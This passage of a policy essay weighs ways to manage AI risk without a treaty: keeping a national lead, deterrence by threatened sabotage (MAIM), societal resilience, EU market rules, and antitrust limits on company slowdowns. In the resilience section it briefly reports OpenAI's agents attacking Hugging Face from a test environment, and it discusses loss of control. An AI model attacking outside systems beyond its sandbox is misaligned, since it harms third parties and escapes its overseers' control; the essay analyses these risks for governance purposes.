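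The lead could also shrink through chip sales, stolen parameters, better Chinese chips, or training on the outputs of American models. Some of the people who most want to keep the lead have shown little interest in using the time it provides for safety work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the Chinese threat in an essay against safety regulation. Their commercial interest doesn't make the threat imaginary, but if nobody uses the lead for safety work, it only makes the danger arrive sooner.

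### Threatening to sabotage dangerous projects

Two months after his advertisement, Wang helped to write a proposal under which neither country could safely win. He, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

1. A state sees that a rival's project may soon produce superintelligence. It fears that the rival will dominate it or lose control of the system.
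2. It threatens to disable the project. It could start by secretly corrupting training runs, move on to open cyber attacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort.
3. The rival expects the project to fail and holds back. Because it can make the same threat, the first state holds back too.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI programmes they fear, which requires no international agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may even be the default, and lists precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyber attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber attacks on North Korea's. These cases show that states sabotage programmes they fear, but they are poor evidence that the threat of sabotage deters anyone. All three governments had gone ahead with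 their programmes, and Iran and North Korea continued after the attacks.

Timing makes detection harder than it was for nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can wait for an attack and still retaliate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state must instead find a dangerous project and stop it before it succeeds. Suppose 2 in 100 large projects are dangerous, and intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the harmless ones. About 73 per cent of their alarms would be false, and each false alarm could lead to an attack on an ordinary data centre.

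MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Unlike a nuclear test, which is a single event, a model's ability to do AI research improves gradually, so two governments can honestly disagree about when it has become intolerable.

Sabotaging rival AI projects could also lead to escalation. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that victims could tell who had attacked them, or that they could retaliate. They might not even notice an attack. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, so one more failure would hardly stand out. Secret sabotage can delay a project, but it doesn't work as a warning if the victim mistakes it for a hardware fault. An attacker who sabotages a project openly to send a warning risks starting a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that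 if data centres become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would do nothing while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. On this view, states will be tempted to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends, so the useful question is how to keep sabotage from escalating out of control. This is a good answer to the objection that MAIM is too aggressive, but not to the objection about detection. The original proposal includes measures meant to address detection: clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and more transparency about what happens inside them. But rivals would have to explain their red lines and let each other see inside their data centres, so the stable version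 of MAIM is already close to an arms control agreement.

### Making societies harder to harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They also think restricting access to powerful models to prevent misuse would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed once somebody got around the restrictions.

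Some people would rather put defences where attacks arrive than in the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email provider can filter messages for suspicious senders and links. These filters work whichever country the model came from, and they don't require that country's consent.

Events in 2026 support part of this. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they could find flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers did. But according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, access to the model was exclusive to members. This kind of resilience therefore depends on restricting access, because defenders keep their head start only while attackers lack an equally good model. If owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines every two months, one in eight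 will still be open to attack after six months, by which time open-weight models may have caught up.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after meeting the White House Accord's signatories on 3 December, the administration repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". If a later discovery did, banks and governments everywhere would have to change their encryption at once, even though encryption takes a long time to replace.

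Biological defences include screening DNA orders, monitoring sewage for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that AI-designed variants of toxins could get past DNA-screening software, and worked with suppliers to fix the software before publishing. The updated software still missed about 3 per cent of the variants most likely to work. A buyer can also order from a supplier that doesn't screen orders, perhaps in another country.

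The incidents at AI companies fit the essay's argument less well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn from a technology's early failures as it spreads, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, before the models were released. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the attack caused no known deaths and that the victim detected it. The main question is whether the worst failures will also leave survivors who can learn from them. People who think they might not will want some limits on development too, even if emergency planning improves.

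### Rules that travel from one market

The EU can regulate foreign companies without a treaty by making its rules a condition of selling to about 450 million people. Companies then follow these rules everywhere because making separate versions of a product would cost more. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. Other governments may also copy these rules.

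One jurisdiction's rules for frontier models seem able to protect people elsewhere, because developers train a model once and sell it worldwide. A test they run to meet EU rules also protects customers in Brazil. Most leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, and OpenAI wrote one document to cover both EU and California requirements.

But a developer can easily block users by location, and several have changed or withheld products in Europe:

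- Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 and kept it out of the EU until July.
- OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month in 2023 after a ruling by the privacy regulator. It returned with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.
- Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until 2025, blaming EU competition law.
- Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, excluded companies and individuals based in the EU from using the models directly.

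Most of these disputes concerned privacy or competition law, so they are weak evidence of how companies will react to the AI Act's safety duties. Testing a model for dangerous skills costs little compared with losing the European market. Delaying training by six months would cost much more, and companies required to do so might leave the market or sell Europeans an older model.

The EU can't use access to its market to influence a military project, or a developer that doesn't want European customers. Its power over models still in testing is also disputed. California may be better able to regulate OpenAI and Anthropic, because they have their headquarters there and can't avoid its law by blocking users in the state.

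### Companies that slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for companies to coordinate their pace, which led to a lawsuit within a week. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes the proposed class action, in which AI subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI) of illegally agreeing to slow development. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that AI may be risky, but argue that companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Their evidence of a deal appears thin, consisting largely of public statements.

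An actual deal would carry more legal risk. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a bare agreement to produce less without weighing its benefits. If a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a slowdown as a bare agreement to produce less, in which case a safety argument would be unlikely to save it. The firm cites a 1978 case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work endangers the public. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

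Companies can do a good deal to manage the risk without an international agreement. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that American agencies said in 2014 that firms could generally share technical information about cyber threats. It says AI companies could probably share model vulnerabilities and incident reports in the same way. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development carries much more antitrust risk. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

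The form of an agreement between companies also affects their legal risk. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* notes that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they cooperated on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies would be in a stronger legal position if they agreed on minimum precautions and left each other free to exceed them.

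Nobody has settled how far AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and AI Central found that the antitrust agencies had held a consultation but issued no replacement. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether safety cooperation needs special protection. New guidance would reassure companies only partly, because it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages. Encouragement from the White House wouldn't give companies immunity either, since the Supreme Court rejected that defence in a 1940 case against oil companies.

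Officials have reason to be wary of letting leading AI companies write the rules. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, since both can keep out newcomers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few aligned companies writing the rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the standards body the three companies are planning would have no government oversight. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports the EU official's argument that competition reduces AI risk. Competition plausibly reduces faults that customers notice, but it is much less likely to reduce dangers to people who never bought the product.

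Even if a slowdown were legal, it would cover only the companies that joined. Clubic notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg responded to the call without endorsing it, and no Chinese developer is known to have joined. Companies that slowed down would soon have to decide how much of their lead to give up.

### Which risks each route could cover

Some of these routes need no treaty but still depend on tacit cooperation, in which rivals hold back because each expects the others to do the same.

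| Route | Misuse | Accidents | Loss of control | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lead | Months of protection, until others have similar models | Adds little to domestic law | Enough only if the leader learns to control AI in time and can stop dangerous projects elsewhere | Restraint by its own competing companies |
| Threats of sabotage | Little use against criminals with copies of a model | None | Might delay large, visible projects | Red lines that rivals understand, and some openness |
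| Resilience | Could be enough for most cyber attacks, less so for a pathogen | Could be enough for most | Could limit a contained incident, but not a system that defeats the defences | Warnings about software flaws and outbreaks |
| One market's rules | Help with closed models sold there | Could be enough within that market | Help only if they cover internal development | Companies that want to keep selling there |
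| Company coordination | Helps with closed models | Helps, through shared incident reports | Could be enough only if every leading developer joined | Restraint by rivals, and legal permission |

The case for an international agreement is weakest for accidents, since domestic regulators can deal with most of them. Resilience could also keep most cyber misuse tolerable if defenders get the best models first and act quickly. It helps less against an engineered pathogen, which could spread before anyone had a vaccine.

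Every route in the table for managing the risk of loss of control depends on others' restraint, unless one country gets far enough ahead to impose its will. A government that tried to get that far ahead would give its rivals the strongest reason to sabotage it.
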